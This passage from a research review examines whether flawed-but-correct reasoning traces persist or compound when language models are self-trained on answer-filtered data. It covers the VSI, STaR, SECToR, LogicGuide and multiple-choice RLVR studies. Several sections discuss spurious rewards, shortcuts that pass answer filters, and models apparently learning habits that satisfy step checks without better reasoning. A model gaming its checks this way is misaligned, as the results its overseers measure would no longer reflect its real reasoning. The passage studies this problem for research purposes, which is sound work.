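| MiniMax-M3 | 34.4% | 6% | 8.7% to 7.2% |

MiniMax-M3's figures would be closest to the true rates, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. Its figures would also show the smallest change, so a judge can estimate the error rate about right and still be poor at detecting a trend. The three commercial models in the table date from February and March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

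Wang and colleagues improved error detection by having several models examine a solution independently and then debate their findings under a moderator. Single runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, caught 52 to 55 percent of wrong steps, while three copies debating caught 78.6 percent. False alarms rose from about 6 to 14 percent, but *J* improved from roughly 0.47 to 0.65. The debate cost $12.35 for the whole set, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Opus 4.6, a difference that matters when an experiment needs thousands of judgements.

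The results were much weaker on DeltaBench, a collection of long traces from mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, the gpt-oss jury 61.5 and GPT-5.4 61.8 on balanced F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of valid steps left unflagged. Random guessing would score 50. A judge calibrated on competition solutions may therefore be badly miscalibrated for other traces.

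Wang and colleagues also ran a jury on 1,920 solutions by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American competition for high-school students. The jury found at least one defect in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with right answers, or 33 percent. If it caught 80 percent of flawed traces and wrongly flagged 10 percent of sound ones, the true share would also be about 33 percent. If it wrongly flagged 25 percent of sound traces, the true share would be only 14 percent. No humans labeled these traces, so it is unclear which estimate is closer. The jurors were also instructed to flag every step that contained or built on an error, with no exception for errors the model later repaired.

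### Wrong steps that the answer does not use

Repaired errors are common in reasoning models, which write long traces and often check their work or switch approach partway. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to wrong steps in such traces. They divided 1,260 traces from five models into small steps, used Gemini models to connect each step to the earlier ones it relied on, and had a Gemini model judge whether each reasoning step was valid. The connections show whether a wrong step contributed to the final answer.

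On AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the three reasoning models produced this average pattern:

- 79.6 percent of wrong steps did not contribute to any final answer.
- 14.4 percent contributed to a wrong answer.
- 6.0 percent contributed to a right answer.

Wrong steps in the last group are the clearest cases of flawed reasoning behind a right answer. But the 6.0 percent figure is a share of wrong steps, so it isn't a trace-error rate.

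A raw count of wrong steps can mislead. On the 30 AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B made 123 wrong steps, about 50 percent more than the 83 made by its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But only 25 of QwQ's wrong steps fed into an answer, compared with 55 of Qwen2.5's. If training moved a model from Qwen2.5's style to QwQ's, a judge that counted every wrong step would report more errors, even though fewer of them fed into answers.

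Of the wrong steps that the models used to reach an answer, 12 of QwQ's and 3 of Qwen2.5's led to a correct one. These counts don't establish that QwQ had the higher trace-error rate, because one trace can contain several wrong steps and the two models may have solved different numbers of problems.

Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unused wrong steps by hand. In 40 percent of cases the model had switched to a different strategy, in 33 percent it had explicitly corrected the step, and in 10 percent it had rejected the assumption behind it. Another 10 percent had been classified as unused because the analysis missed a connection to a later step. The rest were irrelevant facts.

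An abandoned line of reasoning that the model never withdraws is hard to classify, unlike an explicitly corrected step, because the false statement stands but the answer doesn't depend on it. Counting these cases separately would let readers see whether they affect a trend. Phrases such as "wait" are not enough to identify repairs, since models also "correct" steps that were fine. When a model explicitly replaced an earlier step, 64 percent of the original steps were valid, compared with 84 percent of the replacements.

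The finding that most wrong steps go unused looks fairly robust. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces using GPT-5.1 to trace the connections, the unused share barely changed, from 89.3 to 89.7 percent. The share of wrong steps that contributed to right answers was much less stable, rising from 3.7 to 9.2 percent. This small group matters most for the trace-error rate and is also the hardest to measure. The judge's verdicts were imperfect too. Human checkers reviewed 153 steps it had called wrong and agreed fully on 61 percent and partly on another 19 percent.

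The type of problem also affects the count. For Qwen2.5, 3.6 percent of wrong steps led to a right answer on AIME and 23.3 percent did on GPQA, where the model only has to pick one of four options. A trace-error rate from one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Gains from format and length

Accuracy can also rise because a model learns to put its answers where the scoring program reads them, or to finish before it hits the length limit. Training can teach both quickly without improving the reasoning.

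Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, proposed a measure called latent improvement to separate these effects. They trained models with GRPO on problems chosen for their similarity to a test, and called a response ill-formed if the program could not extract an answer, including when the response ran past 8,192 tokens. They assume that readable responses are at least as likely to be right as responses in general. Dividing the initial accuracy by the initial share of readable responses therefore gives an upper limit on how often the model was right before training, and the improvement must be at least

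final accuracy − (initial accuracy / initial share of readable responses)

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 69.6 to 85.1 percent, a gain of 15.6 points before rounding. The latent improvement was 6.0 points, which implies that about 88 percent of the initial responses were readable. Up to 9.5 points of the gain could therefore have come from format and length. Both figures may be slightly high because Hübotter and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run after smoothing.

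Another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, went from 52.5 to 60.0 percent on AIME 2024, but its latent improvement was −26.3 points. Only about 61 percent of its initial responses were readable, and if the others had been right equally often, the model would have started at 86 percent. That estimate is probably too high, since long unfinished attempts tend to come from hard problems. The bound therefore doesn't show that the model's reasoning got worse, but it leaves open the possibility that the whole gain came from finishing on time.

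Latent improvement also depends only on whether answers are right, so a flawed-but-correct trace counts in full. Learning the format can even change the measured trace-error rate. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 60 give a readable right answer, and 20 percent of those have flawed reasoning. Another 20 reach the right answer in a form the program can't read, and 40 percent of those are flawed. Once the model learns the format, all 80 count as correct, and the measured trace-error rate rises from 20 to 25 percent although the reasoning hasn't changed. Researchers could detect this by rescoring the earlier model's outputs with a more lenient answer extractor. For truncated responses, they would have to run the earlier model again with a higher length limit.

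## Repeated fine-tuning on arithmetic and mathematics

Researchers who repeat the loop on mathematics problems usually report only accuracy, but Zhang also counts correct answers reached through bad arithmetic in the first and fifth rounds. Zhang concludes that errors compound when the filter checks only final answers. However, the paper's counts for ordinary answer filtering suggest that errors persist rather than compound.

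### Verified Self-Improvement

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote eight solutions per problem, about 59,800 in total, and Zhang fine-tuned it on the solutions that an acceptance rule let through. The experiment compared five conditions:

- No filter: keep one random solution per problem, right or wrong.
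- Answer filter: keep every solution with the right final answer.
- Majority vote: keep every solution whose answer matches the most common of the eight, without looking at the reference answer.
- Verified Self-Improvement (VSI): keep a solution only if its answer is right and its working passes three further checks.
- VSI with DPO: add direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour one over the other. Here the favoured solution had passed every check, while the other had the right answer but had failed at least one.

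The first of the three further checks recomputes every equation a program can find in the trace and requires at least 80 percent to be right. The second tracks named quantities and rejects a trace if any of them changes by more than half between mentions more than two steps apart. The third enforces common-sense limits, such as that the number of people can't be negative.

In round one, the answer filter kept 46,836 solutions and VSI kept 30,983. VSI discarded about 34 percent of the solutions with right answers, and Zhang calls all of these lucky guesses, which seems too strong. The first check rejects a trace for a slip even if the model goes on to correct it. The second would reject a sound trace that wrote "total = 20" for the apples and, four steps later, "total = 50" for all the fruit.

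Accuracy on the 1,319 test problems developed as follows.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Answer filter | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Majority vote | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| VSI | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
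| VSI with DPO | 80.5% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 91.2% |

VSI also raised accuracy on 500 competition problems from MATH, which were not used in training, from 45.5 to 51.2 percent. The answer filter raised it only to 46.2 percent. Adding DPO made little difference. By the end of DPO training, the model ranked 63 percent of the pairs correctly, up from 46 percent, but the loss was still 0.684, close to the 0.693 of a model that has learned no preference.

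### The arithmetic check in rounds one and five

In round one, 15.9 percent of the solutions with right answers failed the arithmetic check. The figure for the no-filter condition was 16.5 percent because it came from a smaller random sample of the same model's solutions. For round five, Zhang gives the percentage of solutions that the check rejected, but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. It is most likely a percentage of all solutions with right answers, as in round one, but it could be a percentage of only those in which the program found an equation to check. The table shows the figures as shares of all solutions with right answers under both readings.

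| Right answers that fail the arithmetic check | Round 1 | Round 5, likelier reading | Round 5, other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 16.5% | 21.2% | 15.1% |
| Answer filter | 15.9% | 15.3% | 12.1% |
| VSI | 15.9% | 9.1% | 8.0% |

The more likely reading is that the rate under the answer filter hardly changed, so this kind of error persisted. In the odds model, such a small change over four rounds means that traces with no flagged arithmetic reached the right answer only about 1 percent more often than traces with some. Harmless slips, repaired errors and false alarms would all produce that pattern, since none of them affects the answer. On the other reading, the flaws slowly washed out, and neither reading shows them compounding.

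The arithmetic check is one of three checks on the working. Zhang writes that the share of right answers passing all three "stays flat or drifts down" under the answer filter. A downward drift would mean that flagged traces became somewhat more common, but the paper gives no figures for it. Zhang takes the result only as confirmation that answer filtering does not improve reasoning.

On the likelier reading, the no-filter condition looks more like compounding. But the error rate rose mainly because the model produced fewer right answers without flagged arithmetic. Applying the percentages to the counts of right answers shows that these fell from about 39,100 in round one to 30,100 in round five, while flagged traces rose only from about 7,700 to 8,100.

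If retraining reproduced the training data exactly, training without a filter would change nothing, so something other than faithful imitation must have caused that loss. The model's solutions to the same problem also became much more alike. Without a filter, a standard measure of their word overlap doubled from 0.32 to 0.64, while under the answer filter it rose from 0.31 to 0.41.

VSI's improvement is harder to interpret because VSI used the same checks to select its training data and to score its reasoning. A model trained on traces that pass these checks will probably learn to write traces that pass them. It might do so by reasoning better, or by picking up habits that help traces pass without improving the reasoning.

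The 80 percent threshold creates one such habit, writing more equations. A trace with four equations fails if one is wrong, but a trace with five can contain one error and still pass. If a model gets each equation wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, 18.5 percent of its four-equation traces fail, but only 3.3 percent of its six-equation traces do. By round five, the VSI model wrote an average of 5.8 equations per solution, the answer-filtered model 4.4 and the unfiltered model 3.5. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the number of equations rather than their accuracy.

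Traces with no readable equation pass the arithmetic check automatically. They made up 11.6 percent of right answers under VSI and 28.7 percent without a filter. This quirk works in the opposite direction, because it hides errors in the unfiltered condition. The net effect of the two quirks is unclear.

Zhang also audited 100 rejected right answers by hand and estimated false rejections at 2.8 percent for the answer-filter condition. An audit of 100 solutions gives whole percentages, so 2.8 percent must be a share of something else. If it is a share of all right answers, about 8 percent of the rejections were mistaken. That is low enough for the checker to be useful, but the audit covered only rejected traces, so it can't show how often the checker passed misread questions and other errors.

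### Why accuracy levelled off

Zhang attributes the plateau under the answer filter to compounding errors, but accuracy fell only from a peak of 86.6 percent to a final 85.8 percent, a difference of about ten test problems. Zhang reports that repeated evaluations of a model vary by 1 to 2 points, and averages over an unstated number of runs to reduce this noise.

The dip could still be real. Accuracy fell in both of the last two rounds, the majority-vote condition showed the same pattern, and both models also fell a point from their peaks on the MATH problems. But there are only two models, trained on largely similar data, so these results are not four independent confirmations.

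The gap between VSI and the answer filter is much larger, at 5.2 points or nearly 70 test problems, and evaluation noise cannot plausibly explain it. It is unclear whether VSI did better because it removed flawed reasoning, since its training sets were also a third smaller in round one and Zhang did not test discarding the same number of right answers at random.

A smaller training set can help by itself. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 54.8 percent on GSM8K after one round of training on 4,000 of its own correct solutions, but only 51.6 percent with 6,000. The smaller set did better without any check of the solutions' steps. This shows why the missing condition matters, but the results come from a different model and 500 test problems, so we can't use them to estimate how much of VSI's advantage has the same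 cause.

Response length is another possible cause. Zhang cut off test responses at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so the 80.5 percent starting accuracy may be too low. Training on finished solutions may then have taught the models to finish within the limit. VSI may have strengthened this effect, because its consistency check can only reject traces that mention a quantity twice, more than two steps apart, and very short traces can't do that.

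Overfitting could also make accuracy level off without any change in the reasoning. When Singh and colleagues repeated the loop on MATH, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, while test accuracy improved only a little after the first round. On APPS, a smaller set of programming problems, the second round made test results worse. They suspected the model was overfitting to the small number of training problems.

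Zhang's figures do not fit that explanation very well. In round five, the answer-filtered model solved the training problems in about 81 percent of attempts, up from 78 percent in round one but still below its test accuracy. An overfitted model would normally do better on the problems it had trained on. The comparison is rough, because the attempts on training problems were sampled more randomly and had a lower token limit.

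The evidence that errors compound is therefore mostly VSI's advantage, whose cause is uncertain, rather than any measured growth in flawed reasoning. Zhang is more cautious in the discussion section than in the abstract, writing that the stability of each approach over many rounds "remains to be confirmed".

### Four rounds without a decline

If flawed traces damage a model quickly, the damage should appear in other loops that filter by answer and continue training the previous round's model. Costello and colleagues ran such a loop with Gemma-2 models. They sampled ten solutions per problem, discarded those with wrong answers and kept at most one of the rest. They trained each round only on 2,000 newly generated solutions, so that a growing training set could not explain any improvement.

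| GSM8K accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | – |

Neither model got worse, although the larger one had almost stopped improving by round three. The smaller model's pass@20 rose from 76.0 to 83.0 percent in the first round and then stayed there. Later rounds mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Some of the first-round gain may have come from better formatting, since an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly.

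Costello and colleagues also trained the smaller model for one round on 2,000 unfiltered solutions. Accuracy reached only 45.1 percent and pass@20 fell to 71.6, so removing wrong answers clearly helped when the number of training examples was equal. This comparison tests the answer filter more fairly than Zhang's, in which the unfiltered condition had about a sixth as many training examples in round one.

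These results make it unlikely that answer filtering always harms accuracy within a few rounds. But Costello and colleagues did not count trace errors.

One of their sample solutions shows what the filter lets through. The problem says that Bella bought 11 stamps with snowflakes, 9 more than that with trucks, and 13 fewer with roses than with trucks. Partway through, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gets 26 snowflake stamps, then goes back to 11 because the problem gives that number. It correctly adds 11, 20 and 7 to get 38. It then gives "20 + 7 - 4 = 37" as a check, but the arithmetic is wrong and 37 doesn't match its answer. The filter would still keep the whole solution because the final answer is 38. The false check is a harmless flaw in the odds model's sense.

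### When the working disappears

Kadlčík and Štefánik (2024), in *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*, read traces from before and after self-training and found a different kind of damage. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model that could call a calculator and trained it on Ape210K, a collection of more than 200,000 arithmetic problems that the model had already seen in earlier training.

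Their loop ran continuously rather than in separate rounds. The latest version of the model wrote 16 solutions to a randomly chosen problem, an answer check labelled each one right or wrong, and the labelled solutions went into a pool that the training program drew from. One model learned by SFT from only the solutions with right answers. Another used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a preference method that also learns from solutions with wrong answers and penalizes drifting too far from the original model.

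The researchers then read 20 correct answers to GSM8K problems from each model. The table gives the number of traces with each flaw, and a trace could have more than one.

| | Original | After SFT | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step contradicts earlier ones | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Part of the working is missing | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| There is no working at all | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Units or subjects are missing | 0 | 14 | 0 |
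| Text is incomprehensible | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 43.2% | 27.4% | 52.7% |

Contradictory steps are the closest match to the trace-error rate, but the counts are too small to show a trend. With 20 traces, a count of 4 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 44 percent. A difference as large as 4 versus 1 would arise by chance about a third of the time. The models also solved different sets of problems, and the SFT model's correct answers probably came from easier ones.

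However, the SFT model clearly left out more of its working. All 20 of its traces omitted at least part of it, compared with one before training. Because the model wrote less that could be wrong, the number of traces with false steps fell from four to one, so counting only false steps as flaws would make it appear to have improved.

The answer filter keeps solutions that skip steps as long as the final answer is right. On Ape210K, the SFT model's accuracy rose from 26.3 to 41.2 percent, so the terse style did not prevent improvement there. On GSM8K, where problems take more than three steps on average, accuracy fell by almost 16 points. The filter was not applied to those problems, so it could not select against skipping steps where doing so led to wrong answers. This resembles the earlier example of a shortcut that spreads because it works on most of the training set.

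Repeated training seems to have been necessary for this damage. When Kadlčík and Štefánik collected solutions from the original model just once and trained on those, SFT raised GSM8K accuracy slightly, to 46.1 percent. That model's written reasoning may have stayed intact, but they did not publish flaw counts for it. The KTO results show that a continuous loop doesn't have to destroy written reasoning, although KTO differs from SFT in too many ways to identify what protected it.

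The 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, described in the first section, suggests that steps were flawed rather than missing. Their self-trained model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning on about 15 of every 100 problems, compared with about 9 for the model trained on human-written solutions.

That gap is only weak evidence about compounding, because the figures compare the two models only after training. The self-trained model's error rate may have fallen or risen during training. The human-written solutions also gave the other model better examples to imitate, which would produce a gap even if self-training had no effect on flaws.

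### Error avalanching without reference answers

Many warnings about compounding errors come from loops in which nothing outside the model checks the answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Hugh Zhang and David Parkes (2023) use the term "error avalanching" for one way these loops can fail. The model makes a small mistake, the mistake enters the next training set as if it were correct, and the next model repeats it and adds mistakes of its own.

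Their system, SECToR, taught a 582-million-parameter model to add long numbers. The researchers first trained it on correct examples with up to six digits. From then on, the model had to create its own examples for each greater length, in the following way:

1. The model simplifies a seven-digit sum to a six-digit one by adding the last digits, as children learn to do at school.
2. It guesses the full answer directly from the simpler sum, then simplifies again and makes another guess, up to five times.
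3. The most common of the five guesses becomes the proposed answer.
4. The model solves the same problem with the two numbers swapped. If the answers differ, the program discards the problem.
5. The next version trains on the surviving examples, and learns to give the answers without intermediate steps. It then moves on to eight digits.

The loop succeeded at every length from 7 to 28 digits and broke down at 29. The final model still added numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 52 percent at 32 digits and 0 percent at 35. Zhang and Parkes attribute the breakdown to accumulated errors.

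Swapping the order of the numbers in a sum catches random mistakes, because the model is unlikely to make the same one twice, but it cannot catch consistent ones. If a model always drops a carry in a certain position, it gives the same wrong answer to both versions of the sum, and the example stays in the training data. Checking against an answer key would remove it.

That difference limits what we can learn from SECToR about flawed-but-correct traces. The errors that avalanche in SECToR are wrong answers, which an answer filter removes. Zhang and Parkes say that the same problem stopped earlier loops, including STaR, after a few steps, but STaR had reference answers and Zelikman and colleagues ran it for 36 iterations on GSM8K. Zhang and Parkes also measured how much their checks reduced errors in the generated examples, but did not report a complete self-training run without the checks.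 Their experiment shows that a loop can run for a long time with consistency checks alone, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a loop would fail without them.

The majority-vote condition in the VSI experiment also had no answer key, but it did not collapse. After five rounds, it was less than a point behind the answer filter. The model solved about 80 percent of the problems at the start, so its most common answer was usually right, and majority voting kept about as many solutions as the answer filter (47,561 compared with 46,836). A weaker model's most common answer would more often be wrong, and majority voting could then reinforce its mistakes.

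### Following individual errors

We can't tell from overall rates whether the same errors survive from round to round or new ones replace them. *A Self-Training Method for Machine Reading Comprehension with Soft Evidence Extraction* (Niu, Jiao and colleagues, 2020), an older study of reading comprehension, followed individual errors. It trained a model to answer questions about a text and to pick out the sentence that supports the answer. The model was given the correct answers during training but no labels for the supporting sentences, so it generated those labels itself.

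In each round, the researchers trained a model on the correct answers and on the evidence labels from earlier rounds. The model then labelled more examples, and the researchers added the labels it was most confident about to the training set. They started with a fresh copy of the model each time, so errors could pass between rounds only through the labels, much as they pass through kept solutions in STaR.

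On yes-or-no questions from CoQA, a collection of conversations about short texts, human annotations showed whether the model had picked the right sentence.

- At the start, about 80 percent of its choices were wrong. After three rounds, about 60 percent were.
- The model corrected 27 percent of its initial errors.
- In 4 percent of cases it replaced a correct choice with a wrong one, and such errors tended to survive into the next round.
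- Nearly half of these new errors disappeared again in later rounds.

If the 4 percent refers to all questions, these figures are consistent. Correcting 27 percent of the initial errors lowers the error rate by about 22 percentage points, and the new errors that survived raise it by about 2. Errors propagated in this loop, but corrections outnumbered them by roughly ten to one.

The improvement did not continue on every dataset. On MultiRC, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's first choice of evidence was correct 62.3 percent of the time at the start, 72.7 percent after two rounds and 69.5 percent after three. The decline would not have been visible if the experiment had stopped after round two or compared only the start and the end.

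Choosing a sentence is much simpler than writing a chain of reasoning, and a model that starts with 80 percent errors has plenty of room to improve, so the results do not predict what would happen to a mathematical trace. The method would transfer well, though none of the mathematics experiments above used it. Researchers could take problems that a model solves in every round and record which flawed steps survive, which disappear and which are new.

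Niu and colleagues also tried a stronger language model, RoBERTa-large, on the CoQA questions. Before self-training, it answered 92.6 percent of them correctly but chose the right supporting sentence only 13.8 percent of the time. Self-training raised evidence accuracy to 19.3 percent and left answer accuracy almost unchanged at 92.7 percent. One explanation the researchers offer is that a strong model can use regularities in the questions to answer correctly without the evidence. Guessing also gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

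## Repeated training on tasks where a guess is often right

A model that reasons badly will seldom get a numerical answer right by luck, but on a yes-or-no question it will be right about half the time. In the STaR paper, Zelikman and colleagues found that incorrect working in arithmetic was extremely likely to lead to a wrong sum. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random choice is right 20 percent of the time, and simple heuristics such as similarity in meaning raise that to about 30 percent without any reasoning. STaR lists tasks with a high level of chance performance, "e.g. binary decisions", among the method's important limitations, and calls filtering out bad reasoning on such tasks an open problem.

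### What luck does to the trace-error rate

In the odds model, *b* is the chance that a flawed attempt reaches the right answer, and it is higher when there are fewer possible answers. The table shows the trace-error rate for a model that starts with 40 percent valid attempts. Valid attempts reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and flawed attempts are pure guesses.

| Chance that a guess is right | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
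|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a numerical answer) | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% (ten options) | 14.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 25% (four options) | 29.4% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 50% (yes or no) | 45.5% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Guessing puts many more flawed traces into the first training set and slows their decline, but it doesn't make them more common over repeated training. A shortcut that reliably gives the right answer could make them more common. Such a shortcut is easier to find when there are only two possible answers, because guessing is already right 50 percent of the time rather than 1 percent.

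The STaR paper includes one small test of reasoning quality on a guessable task, CommonsenseQA. It used 50 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the traces for ten questions by how well each trace justified the answer. They were 30 percent more likely to rank the trained model's trace above the untrained model's than the reverse (p = 0.039). This counts against compounding, because the traces being compared were for the same questions and all led to correct answers.

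The workers' ranking is weak evidence, though, because they also preferred the trained model's traces to human-written ones, some of which were very poor, and because a ranking doesn't show how many traces were invalid. One test question asked for the result of instituting civil action. The untrained model chose "going to court" and gave the reason that civil action results in a lawsuit. After training, it chose the same answer, but its reason was that people who go to court are likely to feel hurt feelings.

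### Training only on certified deductions

One remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer, which is feasible in formal logic. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia et al., 2024) does this with a system called LogicGuide. The model translates a problem's assumptions into a formal language, and LogicGuide allows only inferences that follow from them. If the model has formalized "Max is a cat" and "every cat is a mammal", it can conclude that Max is a mammal but not that he is a reptile.

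The guide raised the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA by up to 35 percent on three sets of deduction problems, PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and Syllogism Validity, where the answer is a verdict such as true or false, valid or invalid. It also greatly reduced content effects, the tendency to let prior beliefs about the world interfere with logic. For example, if all dogs are animals and some animals are pets, it doesn't follow that some dogs are pets, because the pets might all be cats. A model that accepts arguments whose conclusions are plausible will get this one wrong, but it will be right whenever plausibility and validity agree, so an answer filter can reward this shortcut.

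Poesia and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA on the models' own traces. They found LogicGuide critical because training only on certified reasoning let the models improve without learning from their own hallucinations. The trained models also did better on ReClor, a harder set of reading questions that test logical reasoning, even when they did not formalize anything.

The result supports the view that unsound traces do harm on tasks with few answers, but it doesn't measure whether that harm grows. The guide also helps the model solve problems, so it can change which problems enter the training set as well as the quality of the traces. It guarantees only that the inferences are sound. If the model mistranslates "some cats" as "every cat", the trace can be wrong about the problem even though the steps that follow are sound.

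### Programs that answer questions about images

Khan, BG and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim that flaws compound in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*. They trained CodeLlama-7B to answer questions about images by writing short Python programs. A program might call an object detector to find the sheep in a picture, then return "yes" if the detector finds any. The answer comes from running the program, so a flawed program cannot simply accompany an answer the model already knew, as a written trace can.

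Khan and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of the about 100 question types in the GQA dataset. They ran each program and kept those that gave the correct answer. Accuracy on separate validation questions improved at first and then fell in later rounds. They attribute the fall to programs that were right for the wrong reasons, which passed the filter and which the model learned to imitate.

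To stabilize the loop, the researchers looked for question types on which training accuracy was falling. For each type, they picked one question the model had got wrong, inspected the program and corrected its reasoning if it was flawed. They then included the corrected program as an example in the prompt whenever the model met a question of that type. With this small set of human corrections, accuracy no longer collapsed. The trained model scored 59.2 percent on GQA, compared with 50.0 percent before training and 53.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

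Even so, 16 question types ended up worse after ten rounds than at the start. The paper classes 13 of them as yes-or-no questions and two as choices between named options, such as "What makes up the lid, plastic or stainless steel?" This fits the guessing explanation, but the count means little unless we know what share of all the question types are yes-or-no. If half are, at least 13 of the 16 would be yes-or-no by chance about 1 percent of the time, but if 70 percent are, that chance rises to more than 20 percent.

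Khan and colleagues also understate the effect of luck. They say that if half of the correct answers are "yes", a program that returns "yes" half the time regardless of the image earns a reward about 25 percent of the time. The figure should be 50 percent, because the program can also be right by answering "no".

Unreliable tools make the problem worse, because they also lower the success rate of sound programs. In one of the paper's examples, a program correctly searches for a squirrel but fails because the detector mistakes a dog for one. Suppose such mistakes leave sound programs right only 60 percent of the time. Each round then multiplies the ratio of sound programs to coin-flip programs by only 1.2. If 70 percent of the answers to some question type are "yes", a program that always returns "yes" is right more often than the sound one, so it becomes more common with each round.

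At least one example suggests that flawed programs survived training. The paper showcases the trained model's program for the question "Are there either tables or cabinets that are not dark brown?" The program answered correctly, but it returns "no" whenever the first table is dark brown, whatever the other tables and the cabinets look like.

But the researchers did not count flawed programs by round, so the experiment shows falling accuracy rather than a rising trace-error rate. The two are less closely linked than the paper suggests. In the odds model, a flaw spreads because it gets more right answers, so accuracy on the training questions can never fall. A fall on some question types points to something the odds model leaves out, such as habits that help on one type of question and spread to another. The number of distinct program structures the trained model wrote also dropped by almost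 half, and that loss of variety could hurt accuracy by itself.

The success of the corrections also doesn't prove that lucky programs were the cause. The researchers corrected programs that had given *wrong* answers, which the filter would have discarded anyway. A good example in the prompt probably helped the model find sound programs for questions it had been failing, which would raise accuracy whether or not lucky programs had been lowering it. According to the paper, testing used the same prompt examples as sampling, so part of the benefit may have come from the prompt rather than the training.

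Khan and colleagues expect further rounds of training to gradually erase the incoherent programs if the model can already answer similar questions properly. Otherwise, they expect the programs to stay until someone supplies a correct example. They did not test this, but it agrees with the theory.

### Changing the wrong options

Reports on reinforcement learning with multiple-choice questions describe similar failures. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that a medical model could reach the correct letter through completely illogical or factually wrong reasoning while its accuracy remained high. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) gives examples of this in models that also process images, and says it occurs with "non-negligible frequency".

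Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied which features of a question let such reasoning through. They call a reward spurious if the model earns it with flawed reasoning. Its probability is the share of flawed attempts multiplied by the chance that a flawed attempt is right, which they model as

*b* = (1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is how strongly the model favours the right option for other bad reasons, for example because the wrong ones are absurd. With λ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6, going from two options to ten lowers *b* only from 55 to 35 percent, because extra options don't reduce *s* unless they are tempting.

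DeepSeek-V3.1 judged samples of responses for spurious rewards, and people checked its judgments. The share of responses that earned a spurious reward was 24.1 percent when questions had two answer options and 9.5 percent when they had ten. In a separate test on medical questions, replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones cut the rate from 26.0 to 11.0 percent.

If λ, *s* and the share of flawed attempts were the same for the two-option and ten-option questions, the formula implies that pure guessing caused about three quarters of the spurious rewards with two options. With ten, it caused less than 40 percent, and systematic preferences caused the rest. In practice, *s* probably falls when there are more options, so this calculation may overstate guessing's share.

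These rates are shares of all responses, so they are not trace-error rates. Guo and colleagues' trained models also got fewer ten-option questions right, scoring about 79 percent on two-option tests and 54 percent on ten-option tests. If the judged responses were as accurate as those test scores, the trace-error rate would have been about 31 percent with two options and 17 percent with ten. This compares question designs and doesn't show whether either rate rose or fell during training.

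The effect on accuracy was less straightforward. Guo and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on versions of the same questions that differed only in their wrong options.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, least tempting wrong answer | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random wrong answer | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, most tempting wrong answer | 53.2% | 47.0% |
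| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

The advantage of training on ten options reverses on the two-option test, where models trained on two options scored 80.3 and 77.6 percent and models trained on ten scored 77.0 and 68.7. The advantage may therefore not come from less guessing. Models seem to adapt to the number of options they train on. After two-option training, they chose A and B disproportionately often on ten-option questions, even though the researchers had spread the right answers evenly over all ten letters. That habit would lower accuracy even if the reasoning were just as good.

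Even when the guess rate is fixed at 50 percent, the quality of the wrong answers affects how well the models score. Models trained with the least tempting wrong answers scored low. During training, they soon got many questions right in every attempt, and their responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues take the short responses as a sign that the models were skipping detailed reasoning, much as Kadlčík and Štefánik's SFT model did on arithmetic. The scores were probably also low because GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every attempt succeeds.

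Removing the answer options gives the most direct comparison with open-ended questions. Guo and colleagues did this with a set of medical questions and tested the resulting models on five medical benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|
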